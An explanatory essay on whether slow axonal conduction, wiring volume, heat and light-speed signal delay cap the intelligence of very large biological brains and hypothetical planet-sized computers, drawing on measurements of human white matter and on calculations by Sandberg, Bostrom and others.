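# Do slow nerve signals and other biological limits cap the intelligence of a very large brain?

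## How nerve signals travel, and what a limit on intelligence could mean

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and contains somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, the cells that receive signals, combine them and send electrical pulses to other cells. Elephants and many whales have larger brains. Writers tend to name the same obstacles to greater intelligence in a brain ten or a thousand times human size: signals have farther to go, the tissue needs more food and blood and gives off more heat, and the cells still communicate through slow chemical steps. They disagree about how much these obstacles matter. Some conclude that brains made of neurons stop improving at or near human size, while others think that only mass, heat and the speed of light limit the size of a mind.

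### The path of a signal

A neuron at rest maintains a small voltage across its outer membrane by pumping ions (charged atoms) from one side to the other. Signals from other cells raise or lower this voltage. Once it passes a threshold, protein valves called ion channels open, sodium ions rush in, and the voltage jumps for about a thousandth of a second. This jump is a pulse that travels along the axon, the long fibre that leads to other cells. The pulse moves forward because the current entering at one point raises the voltage of the membrane just ahead and opens the channels there. Unlike a copper wire, an axon rebuilds the pulse again and again along its length, and each rebuilding takes time.

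The axon branches at its far end, and the branches form junctions with other neurons, called synapses. At most synapses, the pulse releases a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and shifts the voltage of the receiving cell. Whether that cell fires depends on the sum of its inputs. The chemical step takes about 1 millisecond. *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* (Ruthig, Edler von der Planitz and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the travel time on a short route in the human brain. An axon from the area that controls movement to the neighbouring area that registers touch is about 4 centimetres long, and a pulse takes 14.8 milliseconds to travel along it at the paper's estimated speed of 2.7 metres per second. Even between neighbouring areas, travel along the axon takes much longer than the chemical step, though the receiving cell may need several more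 milliseconds to add up its inputs.

Grey matter consists mostly of cell bodies, synapses and local wiring. White matter consists mostly of long axons, many of them wrapped in myelin, a fatty substance that gives the tissue its colour. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, reports that white matter makes up 9% of the brain in the pygmy marmoset, a very small monkey, and about 35% in humans. The corpus callosum, a large bundle of white matter, joins the two halves of the brain.

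### Why thick axons are fast

Current spreading along the inside of an axon meets less resistance if the axon is wide, just as water flows more easily through a wide pipe. A wide axon also has more membrane through which current can leak, but the membrane grows only with the diameter, while the cross-section grows with its square. The standard theory expresses the balance as a length constant, the distance over which a voltage fades to about a third:

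λ = √(r_m / r_i)

Here r_m is the resistance of the membrane around a unit length of axon, and r_i is the resistance of the fluid inside it. For a bare axon of diameter d, r_m is proportional to 1/d and r_i to 1/d², so λ grows as the square root of d. The speed of the pulse also grows as the square root of d.

Myelin changes the relation between an axon's thickness and its speed. According to *Mechanisms of sodium channel clustering and its influence on axonal impulse conduction*, the wrapping reduces the leak and lowers the membrane's capacitance, the charge needed to change its voltage. Both effects let the voltage ahead of the pulse rise sooner. The axon has to rebuild the pulse only at small gaps in the wrapping, the nodes of Ranvier, where ion channels cluster. If the wrapping thickens in step with the axon, r_m stops depending on diameter and λ grows in direct proportion to d. The distance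 between gaps also grows with diameter. *Action potential propagation and synchronisation in myelinated axons* attributes the nearly straight-line relation between thickness and speed mostly to these two facts. The assumption about the wrapping fits human white matter well. Ruthig and colleagues found that the axon makes up about 54% of a fibre's outer diameter both in the corpus callosum and in the short fibres just below the cortex.

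As a rule of thumb, signals in fibres with myelin travel at about 5.7 metres per second for every micrometre (thousandth of a millimetre) of outer diameter. Without myelin, the figure is about 0.75 metres per second. A pulse in a fibre 1 micrometre thick covers 10 centimetres in about 18 milliseconds with myelin and 133 milliseconds without.

Neither rule is exact. *Impact of Morphometry, Myelinization and Synaptic Current Strength on Spike Conduction* cites a measured average of 4.6 for small fibres with myelin, instead of 5.7. For the median fibre of the corpus callosum, 1.19 micrometres thick, the 5.7 rule gives 6.8 metres per second, twice the 3.4 that Ruthig and colleagues estimate from a more detailed formula. The rule for bare axons has speed rising linearly with diameter, whereas theory predicts that it rises with the square root of diameter. *An Optimized Structure-Function Design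 Principle Underlies Efficient Signaling Dynamics in Neurons* partly reconciles the two: data from large invertebrate axons support the square root, while measurements on very fine bare axons in vertebrates fit a straight line. The choice makes only a modest difference at these sizes. For a bare fibre 0.8 micrometres thick, the square-root model in *Simulation insights on the compound action potential in multifascicular nerves* implies about 0.4 metres per second, compared with 0.6 from the rule of thumb.

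Faster axons take up more space. A myelinated axon that is twice as thick carries signals twice as fast, but its cross-section is four times as large. Suppose a brain keeps its shape while its volume grows a thousandfold. Every distance in it grows tenfold. If its axons stay the same thickness, the crossing time (the time a signal takes to go one way from one side to the other) also grows tenfold. To keep the crossing time the same, each long axon must become ten times thicker as well as ten times longer, which multiplies its volume by a thousand. The larger brain then has room for only as many long axons as the small one in the same share of its volume, although it may contain a thousand times as many neurons.

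The science writer Douglas Fox reports a version of this problem in *The Limits of Intelligence*, a 2011 survey of biological limits in Scientific American. Jan Karbowski, a computational neuroscientist, told him that if the corpus callosum grew fast enough to keep both connectivity and delay constant in larger brains, it would push the brain's two halves apart so quickly that the gain would disappear.

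Smaller neurons would shorten the distances instead, but their thinner axons would be noisier. Ion channels sometimes open by chance, and an axon is reliable only because it has many channels. Simon Laughlin, a theoretical neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres, where a single channel opening by accident can set off a pulse. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred.

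### The fastest nerves in the body

Popular accounts often give the speed of nerve signals as 100 or 120 metres per second. By the rule of thumb, a pulse reaches 114 metres per second in a fibre 20 micrometres thick. Such fibres exist, but they run through the limbs. *Clarifying Proprioceptive Training*, a review of research on the sense of body position, gives 70 to 120 metres per second for the fibres, 12 to 20 micrometres thick, that report the stretch and tension of muscles. Even this range may be too high for humans, since textbooks have tended to copy values from cats, whose nerves are faster. In *Conduction velocities of muscle and cutaneous afferents*, Macefield, Gandevia and Burke (1989) stimulated sensory fibres in the hands and feet of human volunteers and timed the fastest pulses between two points higher up the limb. These pulses averaged 67 to 80 metres per second in the arm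 and 53 to 55 in the leg.

Nerve fibres in the brain are far thinner. In *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, an electron-microscope study, the thickest fibre in the human samples was 9 micrometres across. A typical fibre is closer to 1 micrometre.

The signal speed assumed can completely change an argument about brain size. In *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reproduced as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that slow signals limit how big a brain can be while still working as a single unit. Using a speed of 120 metres per second, he calculates that a brain must be smaller than 0.11 cubic metres for a signal to travel between any two points and back in under 10 milliseconds. A sphere of that volume is about 60 centimetres across and has room for some 80 human brains. At 3.4 metres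 per second, the same requirement allows a sphere only 1.7 centimetres across, with a volume of less than 3 cubic centimetres. Human brains are about five hundred times larger than that and still work as single units, so having one mind cannot require a 10-millisecond round trip over typical fibres. Bostrom offers the 10 milliseconds only as an example, and any limit of this kind needs a separate argument for the round-trip time it assumes.

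### Four kinds of limit

The statement that biology limits intelligence can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

The strictest kind of limit is a hard cap, a size beyond which adding tissue cannot improve performance. Hofman argues for one, calculating that a primate brain reaches its maximum processing capacity at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the human volume, and becomes less efficient if it grows further. He assumes that the larger brain keeps the design of existing primate brains, and a hard cap does seem to need some assumption like that. Someone free to choose the layout could leave a brain of 3,500 cubic centimetres unchanged and attach more tissue through a thin cable, and it is hard to see why that would make the original part work worse.

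Laughlin doubts that brain function has a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. He expects diminishing returns, as does Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies neural coding. Performance would then keep rising with size, but each added litre of tissue would bring a smaller gain. How much a very large brain could benefit depends on how quickly those gains shrink. If performance rose with the logarithm of volume, every tenfold enlargement would bring the same gain, with no upper limit. If performance instead levelled off towards a ceiling, the effect in practice would be much like a hard cap.

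A larger brain might also think more slowly without losing any other ability. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, describes his distinction between a speed superintelligence, which does what a human does but faster, and a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. A brain could also be slower than ours but better in quality. One ten times as wide as ours, with axons no faster, might need up to ten times as long for any thought that depends on exchanges between its opposite sides, but it might still solve problems that no human can.

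Some obstacles to larger brains constrain evolution but might not constrain an engineer. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of the calories that the body burns at rest; in newborns it uses 65%. A baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal. Animals with enormous brains might therefore leave fewer offspring, but these problems would matter little to someone who grew neural tissue in a tank and pumped in sugar, oxygen and coolant. Even in a living body, Hofman thinks that heat and energy alone are unlikely to constrain the human brain until it reaches at least ten times its present size, citing earlier theoretical work by Peter Cochrane and colleagues. Heinrich Reichert, a developmental neurobiologist in Basel, told Fox that evolution also has to work with parts that have existed for half a billion years. The absence of giant intellects among animals is therefore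 weak evidence about what neurons could do in some other arrangement.

### What counts as intelligence

Whether delay lowers intelligence or only slows it down depends partly on how intelligence is defined. Hofman holds that an intelligent system is limited by its ability to take in large amounts of information and compare it with as many memories as possible, as quickly as possible. By that standard, a brain that slows down as it grows becomes less intelligent simply because it is slower. Researchers who study animal behaviour have no agreed definition, but one view, which *Brain Anatomical Network and Intelligence* takes from a review by Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke, equates intelligence with mental or behavioural flexibility that leads to novel solutions. A slow animal could still be intelligent under that definition.

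In artificial intelligence research, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) takes a middle position on speed. It defines general intelligence by the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult's abilities, and counts speed on simple tasks as one of ten abilities. Each ability has a weight of 10% (Reynolds, 2025, *From Checklists to Clusters*), so a system with no speed at all and full marks elsewhere would score 90 out of 100. Reynolds objects to the equal weights, arguing that a system lacks something essential if it cannot retain new information, but not if it is merely slow.

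It seems best to define intelligence as the range and difficulty of the problems a brain can solve, and speed as the time it takes to solve them. The two are not fully separate, because some problems have deadlines, such as escaping a predator or following a conversation, and because a brain that takes ten times as long over each thought has a tenth as many in a lifetime. But a mathematician who takes a year over a proof is not less intelligent than a clerk who adds up a column of numbers in a minute, and most of the interest in very large brains is in problems like the mathematician's.

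### Starting from biology or from physics

In his survey, Fox starts with neurons as they are in existing animals and examines the constraints that size, wiring, energy use and noise place on bigger brains. He suggests that larger or faster versions of the human brain would soon meet physical limits, though some of his interviewees claim no more than the diminishing returns Laughlin describes.

In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, Sandberg (1999) asks what the laws of physics allow a thinking system of any material to be. He identifies four constraints: how densely its parts can be packed, how fast each part can work, how long signals take to travel between parts, and how much energy the system needs. He also mentions "software limits", such as the difficulty of writing correct programs, but sets them aside. He cites the human brain as an encouraging example because it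 shows that slow, inefficient parts can make up a very powerful system if enough of them work in parallel. Distance matters in his account because no signal can travel faster than light, and the faster a system processes information, the longer the same delay seems from the inside.

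## A planet-sized computer limited only by mass, heat and the speed of light

Sandberg's 1999 paper is about "Jupiter brains", hypothetical computers at least as large as a planet that would run minds as software. Nobody knows how to build one. Imagining such a computer removes the limits specific to neurons, so the limits that remain should apply to any large mind, biological or artificial.

### How large a solid ball can be

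Two of the four constraints, density and processing speed, concern the parts of the machine. Sandberg cites an estimate by the nanotechnology pioneer K. Eric Drexler that molecular memory could store a bit in about ten atoms, or about 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre. Molecules can change state up to about 10¹⁵ times a second. Any faster, and each change would take more energy than the bonds that hold the molecule together. No machine could approach both figures at once, because erasing a bit releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. Sandberg calculates that even a trillion bits in a cubic centimetre, all switching at the top speed, would release 2.8 million watts and vaporise the material.

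Gravity limits the size of the whole. In a ball of radius R and uniform density ρ, the pressure at the centre is

p = 2πGρ²R² / 3

where G is the gravitational constant. Sandberg chooses diamond, since no material held together by chemical bonds is likely to be very much stronger. One of its bonds holds about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules and is 154 picometres (trillionths of a metre) long. Dividing the energy by the cube of the length gives a rough value for the pressure at which the crystal collapses, about 1.6 million times that of the atmosphere. The centre of the ball reaches this pressure at a radius of 9,760 kilometres, about one and a half times the Earth's.

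A material half as dense would allow twice the radius and four times the mass, but signal delays would be longer. Sandberg also describes ways to support larger structures, such as spinning them or charging their parts so that the parts repel each other. He sees no physical limit to the size of a well-balanced structure, though raw materials and energy would eventually run out. The 9,760-kilometre figure therefore applies to a solid ball of diamond, not to thinking systems in general.

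### Heat grows with volume, cooling with surface

A ball that produces heat throughout its interior has to lose all of it through its surface. If its radius doubles, it produces eight times as much heat but has only four times the surface, so it gets hotter. For a ball in space that cools only by radiation, the largest possible radius is

R = 3σT⁴ / q

Here q is the heat produced in each cubic metre, T is the highest temperature the material can stand, measured from absolute zero, and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. If T is 1,000 kelvin, a ball producing one watt per cubic metre could have a radius of up to 170 kilometres.

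One watt per cubic metre is very little compared with the heat output of a human brain, which produces about 20 watts in 1.4 litres, or 14,300 watts per cubic metre. In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg calculates that a ball producing this much heat per cubic metre could have a radius of no more than 2 kilometres, even if its material survived 3,600 kelvin. Living tissue has to stay near 310 kelvin, and at that temperature the same formula limits the radius to 11 centimetres. A ball that size has the volume of about four human brains.

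Real brains can be larger than this because blood carries heat away from the interior. A Jupiter brain could likewise pump coolant to radiators much larger than its own surface, but the pipes take up room. In Sandberg's model of a very large cooled system, the volume of working material grows only with the square of the radius, so its share of the total shrinks as the system grows. A larger system still contains more working material, so heat does not set a hard cap, but each equal gain requires more plumbing than the last.

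The other remedy is to compute slowly. For some kinds of hardware, the heat produced falls with the square of the operating speed. Sandberg considers logic circuits built from quantum dots (tiny traps for single electrons). At full speed, their heat would limit the computer's radius to 470 metres. At 3% of full speed they produce a thousandth of the heat, and the radius can grow to 470 kilometres. Each part then runs about thirty times slower, but the computer has a billion times as many parts, so it performs some 30 million times as many operations per second.

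Sandberg nevertheless concludes that a Jupiter-sized computer would be hard to build and an asteroid-sized one far easier. He expects that any planet-sized computer would either be mostly storage or rely on reversible computing, which avoids most of the heat by not erasing bits.

### The delay ratio

To compare delays across very different systems, Sandberg defines a ratio, S:

S = length / (signal speed × duration of one step)

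The delay ratio is the number of processing steps that one part of a system could complete while a signal crosses the system. For the human brain, he uses a length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres per second and a step of 1 millisecond, which is roughly how long a nerve pulse lasts. This gives a ratio of 0.1 / (100 × 0.001) = 1. He estimates the ratio at 0.001 to 0.01 for a 1999 microprocessor and about 3 for the internet.

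These values depend heavily on what counts as a step. Sandberg gives the internet a length of 1,000 kilometres, which light crosses in 3.3 milliseconds, so a ratio of 3 implies a step of about 1 millisecond. With a step of one processor cycle, about a nanosecond, the ratio is over 3 million. He also mentions intercontinental delays of hundreds of milliseconds, which would put the ratio in the hundreds even with a 1-millisecond step.

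The figure for the brain is just as imprecise. S is about 30 if signals travel at 3.4 metres per second, the estimated speed for a median fibre of the corpus callosum. In a blog post, Sandberg uses delays of up to 100 milliseconds and a step of 10 milliseconds, since neurons seldom fire more than a hundred times a second, and gets a range of 0.1 to 10. It seems safe to say only that signals between parts of the human brain take between a fraction of a step and a few dozen steps.

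A system with a high ratio may still be able to think. Sandberg points out that the effect of a delay depends on the task, so a minute's wait is acceptable for an email but not for a frame of video.

He uses the same reasoning to ask how large a mind like ours could be if its signals travelled at the speed of light. The human mind acts as a whole on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds. In 100 milliseconds light covers

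300,000 km/s × 0.1 s = 30,000 km

so a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend about 30,000 kilometres before delays forced it to slow down. If each exchange needed a question and an answer within that time, the limit would be half as large. Either way, the limit from delay is of planetary size. Light crosses the diamond ball of 9,760 kilometres' radius in 65 milliseconds, so such a mind would about fit inside the largest one.

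*Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness* (2025) derives a similar size from a theory of consciousness. It holds that a unified system can be no wider than the distance light travels during its "coherence window", the time within which its parts must influence each other to count as one system. For windows of 100 to 500 milliseconds, this distance is 30,000 to 150,000 kilometres. However, this limit applies to a single consciousness, and a system might solve hard problems without having one.

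### Bostrom's ten milliseconds

Bostrom's calculation in *Superintelligence* has the same form but a much stricter time limit. He allows 10 milliseconds for a round trip, or 5 milliseconds each way. At 120 metres per second, this limits a biological brain to 0.6 metres across, or 0.11 cubic metres. Bostrom's limit for an electronic system is 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet. A sphere of that volume is 1,050 kilometres across, so signals must travel at 210,000 kilometres per second, or 70% of the speed of light, to cross it in 5 milliseconds. Bostrom confirms this speed in an endnote and adds that signals at full light speed would allow 1.8 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres.

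The electronic system is eighteen orders of magnitude larger than the biological one by volume, entirely because its signals are faster. Electronic signals travel about 1.75 million times as fast as the fastest nerve pulses, and cubing that ratio gives about 5 × 10¹⁸. The 10 milliseconds don't affect the comparison because they apply equally to both systems.

The time allowed for signals to cross the brain has a large effect on its absolute size, because volume grows with the cube of that time. If Bostrom had allowed 100 milliseconds each way, as in Sandberg's calculation, his biological brain could have been 12 metres across, with 8,000 times the volume. With the same delay but the signal speed of a typical callosal fibre, it could have been 34 centimetres across. Another endnote in Bostrom's book gives delays of up to 100 milliseconds within the human central nervous system, twenty times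 the 5 milliseconds each way that his 10-millisecond round trip allows.

The calculation also assumes that every connection is as fast as the fastest nerve and takes up no room. An axon must be 20 micrometres thick to reach such speeds. The 0.11 cubic metres would hold only about 1.2 billion 30-centimetre axons of that thickness, even with nothing else in it. Eighty human brains, which have roughly the same total volume, contain about 7 trillion neurons, so only one neuron in several thousand could have a fast axon of that length.

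Heat limits the electronic system too. By Sandberg's formula, a ball 1,050 kilometres across that cooled only through its surface, with that surface at 1,000 kelvin, could produce about a third of a watt of heat per cubic metre. Brain tissue produces more than 40,000 times as much.

Besides signal delay, Bostrom mentions metabolism, cooling and development time as obstacles to a larger brain. One of his endnotes adds crowding by white matter and the blood's limited capacity to carry off heat. The figure of 0.11 cubic metres is best read as the brain size that a single assumed delay would allow if there were no other limits.

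### Wiring at the speed of light

Even with faster signals, the connections must still fit. Sandberg leaves wiring out of his blog post, though he acknowledges that it is likely to matter a great deal. His 1999 paper does include wiring in a worked example called Zeus, a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the Earth's mass. Its processing nodes are 0.3 millimetres wide, the distance light travels in the picosecond (a trillionth of a second) that a node takes for one step. Each node has 100 links to others. Only one link in a hundred runs to a distant part of the ball, and each has a cross-section of 0.01 square micrometres.

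Even with so few long links, the wiring takes up about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes. Sandberg therefore puts the nodes in a surface layer 1,350 metres deep, which he compares to a cortex, and fills the interior with links. In a larger ball, the links would take up even more space relative to the nodes. If the number of nodes grows with the cube of the radius and the average length of a long link grows in proportion to the radius, the total volume of the links grows with the fourth power of the radius.

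White matter takes up a larger share of larger primate brains. The need to connect distant points in a three-dimensional body creates pressure towards this even when signals are fast, as Zeus shows. Axons make the pressure more severe because they must also become thicker to keep delays down, whereas a thicker optical fibre carries light no faster.

Zeus is also at only 4 kelvin, barely warmer than the 3 kelvin of space, so its surface can radiate only 10 billion watts, about as much power as 500 million human brains use. Almost all of its computing would therefore have to be reversible.

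### Fast parts under slow wholes

A node in Zeus would complete about 40 billion steps while a signal crossed the ball. Sandberg thinks Zeus could still be a mind, which would mean that a mind doesn't need a delay ratio near 1. He argues from how people react quickly even though their brains are slow as a whole.

In Sandberg's account, small local systems do most of the brain's basic processing and control much of perception and behaviour on their own. Slower systems, each made up of many local ones, regulate them when necessary. Conscious awareness can lag several hundred milliseconds behind the lower levels, yet people feel that they act in real time. Sandberg notes that they also feel like a single person, even after the corpus callosum is removed. He conjectures that a much larger mind could have more levels of the same kind. Its highest level would be very slow, but most of its performance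 would come from the fast levels beneath.

The reply depends on how much work can stay local. Suppose a large mind is looking for a proof. If its modules could test thousands of possible steps separately and pass on only the few that succeeded, a long crossing time would barely slow the search. If every step had to combine memories from opposite sides, each would take at least one crossing, so the mind would be slow but could still find the proof. The hierarchy keeps delay from becoming a hard cap in either case, but it preserves speed only for problems that divide into parts. Sandberg's evidence that the hierarchy could be extended much further is also weak, since it comes from one example, the human brain, where delays are short.

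A system with very long delays might also stop being one mind. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an essay on communication delay and the pace of thought, describes human societies in which messages took months to arrive, more than a billion times the millisecond or so that the essay treats as the basic step of thought. Groups developed new ideas much faster than they could share them, and languages and cultures split. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026) considers hypothetical minds built around black holes, and treats delay as a major factor in whether such a mind would be one intelligence or a loose federation. In one with a radius of 1 parsec, a signal would take about 3.3 years to travel from the centre to the outer shell. The workshop report also suggests a communication system with several tiers, much like Sandberg's hierarchy.

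Zeus does worse than those early societies on the essay's measure, with a figure of 40 billion against their billion. But a node 0.3 millimetres wide has no culture of its own that could drift away from the rest. To judge whether Zeus could stay unified, it seems more relevant to compare the crossing time with how long a module takes to change its goals or beliefs. A person's convictions change over days or years, so modules with equally stable convictions could stay in agreement across a planet, and perhaps across a much larger structure, even if each did a great deal of work between messages.

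### Small and fast, or large and slow

By contrast, Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and computer hardware, thinks a computer ten billion times smaller than a planet-sized one would probably be the better choice. A large system can store more, but it transmits information less efficiently, has trouble getting rid of heat and wastes time waiting for signals, which can't travel faster than light.

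How much signal delay matters depends on how fast the mind thinks. Light takes 42 milliseconds to cross a distance equal to the Earth's diameter. A mind running at human speed would hardly notice this delay, but to one that thinks a million times faster it would feel like about twelve hours. Sandberg and Cannell disagree more about which of these minds someone would want to build than about the physics.

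*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a recent version of the case for speed. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the supplement puts the fastest neurons at about a hundred pulses a second. Even if a computer needed a thousand switching operations in sequence to do the work of one pulse, it could still think 10,000 times faster than a human. This argument leaves out the distance between parts. By Sandberg's calculation, a mind that is 10,000 times faster has to act as a whole within 10 microseconds, in which time light travels 3 kilometres. A mind a million times faster would have to fit within 30 metres. Each tenfold gain in speed divides the available volume by a thousand.

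Heat limits how fast and compact a brain-like machine could be. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that an artificial copy of the brain made of equally efficient parts would use about 10 watts at a thousand steps per second, 10 kilowatts at a million, and 10 megawatts at a billion, which would make a device of that size hotter than the surface of the Sun. Shrinking the brain does not help, because a brain a tenth as wide with the same power output and no active cooling would reach about 1,180 kelvin. He also concludes that, for a fixed supply of power, a slow system with a huge memory is fundamentally more capable than a fast one with a small memory. His energy argument therefore gives some support to large, slow minds, even though he also makes a case for compact machines.

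Cannell also notes that brains and computer chips are both about as wide as the distance a signal can travel in one step. The fastest axons carry a pulse about 10 centimetres in a millisecond, the brain's shortest step, and signals in a computer cover roughly the same distance in a one-nanosecond cycle. The comparison assumes that the brain's signals really move at 100 metres per second. Cannell takes the match as a sign that both are well designed for their speed. But it does not rule out useful growth in either, since engineers also build warehouse-sized supercomputers, where a signal takes more than a hundred cycles to travel 30 metres of cable.

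## Signals between the two halves of the brain, from shrew to whale

The axons that join the left and right hemispheres of the human brain are about 11 or 12 centimetres long. In *Time is of the essence*, Ringo and colleagues (1994) estimated that a signal takes more than 25 milliseconds to travel along an axon of average thickness between the two temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain. They conjectured that this delay helps explain why the two hemispheres do different work.

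One crossing at that speed does little harm. But in many computations, groups of neurons have to send signals back and forth until they settle on an answer, and ten crossings would take a quarter of a second. Neurons in the same small patch of cortex, the brain's outer layer of grey matter, can reach each other in about a millisecond, so the travel time for ten exchanges would be only about 10 milliseconds. Signals cross faster along thicker axons, but Ringo and colleagues argued that there are too few of these to carry a finely detailed computation. A detailed task with a deadline therefore runs faster if all the neurons it needs are in one hemisphere. Tasks that share neurons then gather on the same side, and the hemispheres specialise. Ringo and colleagues predicted strong specialisation in elephants, whales and dolphins too, since signals have even farther to travel in their large brains.

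The argument would fail if most axons were much faster than Ringo and colleagues assumed, or if there were enough fast axons to carry the signals needed for detailed work.

### A few fast axons at every brain size

In 2008 the neuroscientist Samuel Wang and his colleagues published measurements of about 115,000 axons from 14 species of mammal, from shrews to whales. They calculated that a signal would cross the brain in 1 to 5 milliseconds along the widest axons, whatever the brain's size, but would take hundreds of milliseconds along the thinnest axons in macaques. Humans have a similar spread. *The brain timewise* (Hari and Parkkonen, 2015) gives crossing times of 3 to 300 milliseconds between the human hemispheres, based on the thickness of axons in the corpus callosum.

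Large brains keep some signals fast by adding a few very thick axons, while the rest stay about as thin as in smaller brains. In *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, Daniel Liewald and colleagues compared three human brains with that of a macaque. In random samples, the average axon was less than 1 micrometre thick in nearly every region of both species. The thickest human axon measured 9 micrometres, compared with 6.5 for the thickest they could find in the macaque. The longest axons within a human hemisphere run for about 15 centimetres, so a signal would have to travel at 30 metres per second to reach the far end in 5 milliseconds. Axons 10 micrometres thick in the limbs of cats conduct at about 50 metres per second, so the thickest human axons are probably fast enough.

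Such axons are rare because they take up so much room. An axon 10 micrometres thick has 2,500 times the volume of an equally long one that is 0.2 micrometres thick. If only the thick one has myelin, it carries signals about 380 times as fast, according to rules of thumb for the two types of axon.

The human corpus callosum contains roughly 200 million axons. If each had the median thickness that Ruthig and colleagues measured and ran for 11.7 centimetres, together they would fill about 26 cubic centimetres, and a signal would take 34 milliseconds to cross. To cut the crossing time to 5 milliseconds, every axon would have to be about seven times thicker. The bundle would then fill more than 1,200 cubic centimetres, nearly as much as the whole brain. Thickening only one axon in a hundred by the same amount would add just 12 cubic centimetres.

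Adding myelin is a more efficient way to speed up signals, but most axons in the human corpus callosum already have it. In rats, cats, horses, cows and macaques, about 30% of the axons in parts of the corpus callosum have no myelin. In most of the human corpus callosum, fewer than 5% lack it, so an even larger brain could gain little speed by myelinating the rest.

### Why thickening every axon fails

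A short calculation shows that the problem is not peculiar to the corpus callosum. Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, consider a brain in which each of N neurons sends one long axon of thickness D to a distant region. If L is the length of these axons, they fill a volume of about N × L × D². In a brain that consists mostly of such axons, this is also the volume of the brain, about L³, so L must be about D√N. The speed of a signal is B × D, where B is the speed gained per unit of thickness. The delay is the length divided by the speed, and D cancels out:

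T ≈ √N / B

This is Karbowski's point about the corpus callosum, applied to the whole brain. Wen and Chklovskii set B at 5 metres per second for each micrometre, or 5 million per second. The delay is then about 20 milliseconds for the 10 billion neurons they assume in the human cortex, and about 0.6 milliseconds for the 10 million in the mouse cortex. These figures are reliable only to within a factor of ten or so. They are also lower bounds, because a real brain must also fit in cell bodies and local wiring. Thickening all the axons can bring the delay down towards the bound but not below it. The bound grows with the square root of the number of neurons, so a brain with a hundred times as many neurons would have a bound ten times as high.

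The bound for fast axons is lower if only some of a brain's neurons have them. If one human neuron in a hundred had one, N in the formula would fall to 100 million and the bound to 2 milliseconds, which is within the 1 to 5 milliseconds that Wang and colleagues calculated for the widest axons.

The amount of white matter also suggests that most axons have stayed thin as brains evolved to be larger. Across mammals, white matter grows as grey matter to the power 1.23, so an animal with ten times as much grey matter has about 17 times as much white matter. Liewald and colleagues quote a slightly steeper exponent of 4/3, which would mean about 22 times as much. An exponent of 4/3 follows from simple geometry if each cubic centimetre of grey matter sends out the same number of axons, and these grow longer but not thicker. If the axons also thickened enough to keep the crossing time constant, the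 exponent would be at least 2, and ten times the grey matter would need at least a hundred times the white matter. Larger brains connect a smaller share of their neurons directly, which lowers both expected exponents, but probably not by enough for every axon to have thickened this much.

Even with a scaling exponent of 1.23, white matter takes up a larger share of bigger brains. This drawback grows with brain size, but it isn't a hard limit because grey matter keeps growing too.

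The number of connections matters even more than their thickness. Wen and Chklovskii calculate that if every neuron in the human cortex were connected to every other, the wiring would enlarge the brain so much that signals would take several seconds to cross it. In a mouse cortex wired the same way, they would take 50 milliseconds. At most about 10,000 neurons can be fully connected with delays of about a millisecond. Real brains combine dense wiring within groups of about this size with sparse long axons between them. The long axons serve as short cuts, but *Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks* notes that the number of synapses on the shortest path between two neurons still tends to rise as a brain grows, and each synapse adds delay.

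### Speeds measured in living people

The human figures so far come from anatomy, mostly from the thickness of axons in dead tissue. In some patients with severe epilepsy, doctors can measure signal delays more directly. Before surgery, they place thin electrodes deep in the brain to find where the seizures begin. They can then send a brief pulse of current through one electrode and time the response at the others.

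Lemaréchal, Jedynak and colleagues (2022), in *A brain atlas of axonal and synaptic delays*, pooled 774,445 such responses from 780 patients. In patients over 15, the response typically peaked 37 milliseconds after the pulse. Much of that time is the reaction time of neurons at both ends. The team separated this from the travel time along the axons by fitting a mathematical model of the two regions to each response. The median travel time was 10.2 milliseconds, and only 16% of the connections took more than 20. The median distance was 4.3 centimetres, and the median speed was 3.9 metres per second. Calculating the speed from the peak alone would have given 1.1 metres per second.

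If the model is right, travel accounts for little more than a quarter of the typical response time. Doubling every distance in the brain without changing its axons would then delay the peak from 37 to about 47 milliseconds, an increase of 28%. Over a few centimetres, slow neurons add more to the delay than slow axons do, but in a brain ten times as wide, travel would take up most of the response time.

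The numbers also have gaps that probably make the brain look faster than it is. Lemaréchal and colleagues used only responses that peaked within 80 milliseconds, which excludes the slowest connections. They had enough data for 54% of the possible connections within a hemisphere, but only 8% of those between hemispheres. In one of the few examples between hemispheres, a signal took 26 milliseconds to travel from the left frontal lobe to the underside of the right frontal lobe, close to Ringo and colleagues' estimate from anatomy.

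A median also doesn't show the spread among axons that run side by side. Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, combined the same kind of stimulation with brain scans that trace the paths of fibres. They studied four major bundles of white matter in 17 patients. Speeds varied widely within and between bundles, but most connections were slow and a few were very fast. The axon thicknesses the team calculated from these speeds resembled those found in dead tissue, so two very different methods support this pattern.

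### How the method of measurement affects the answer

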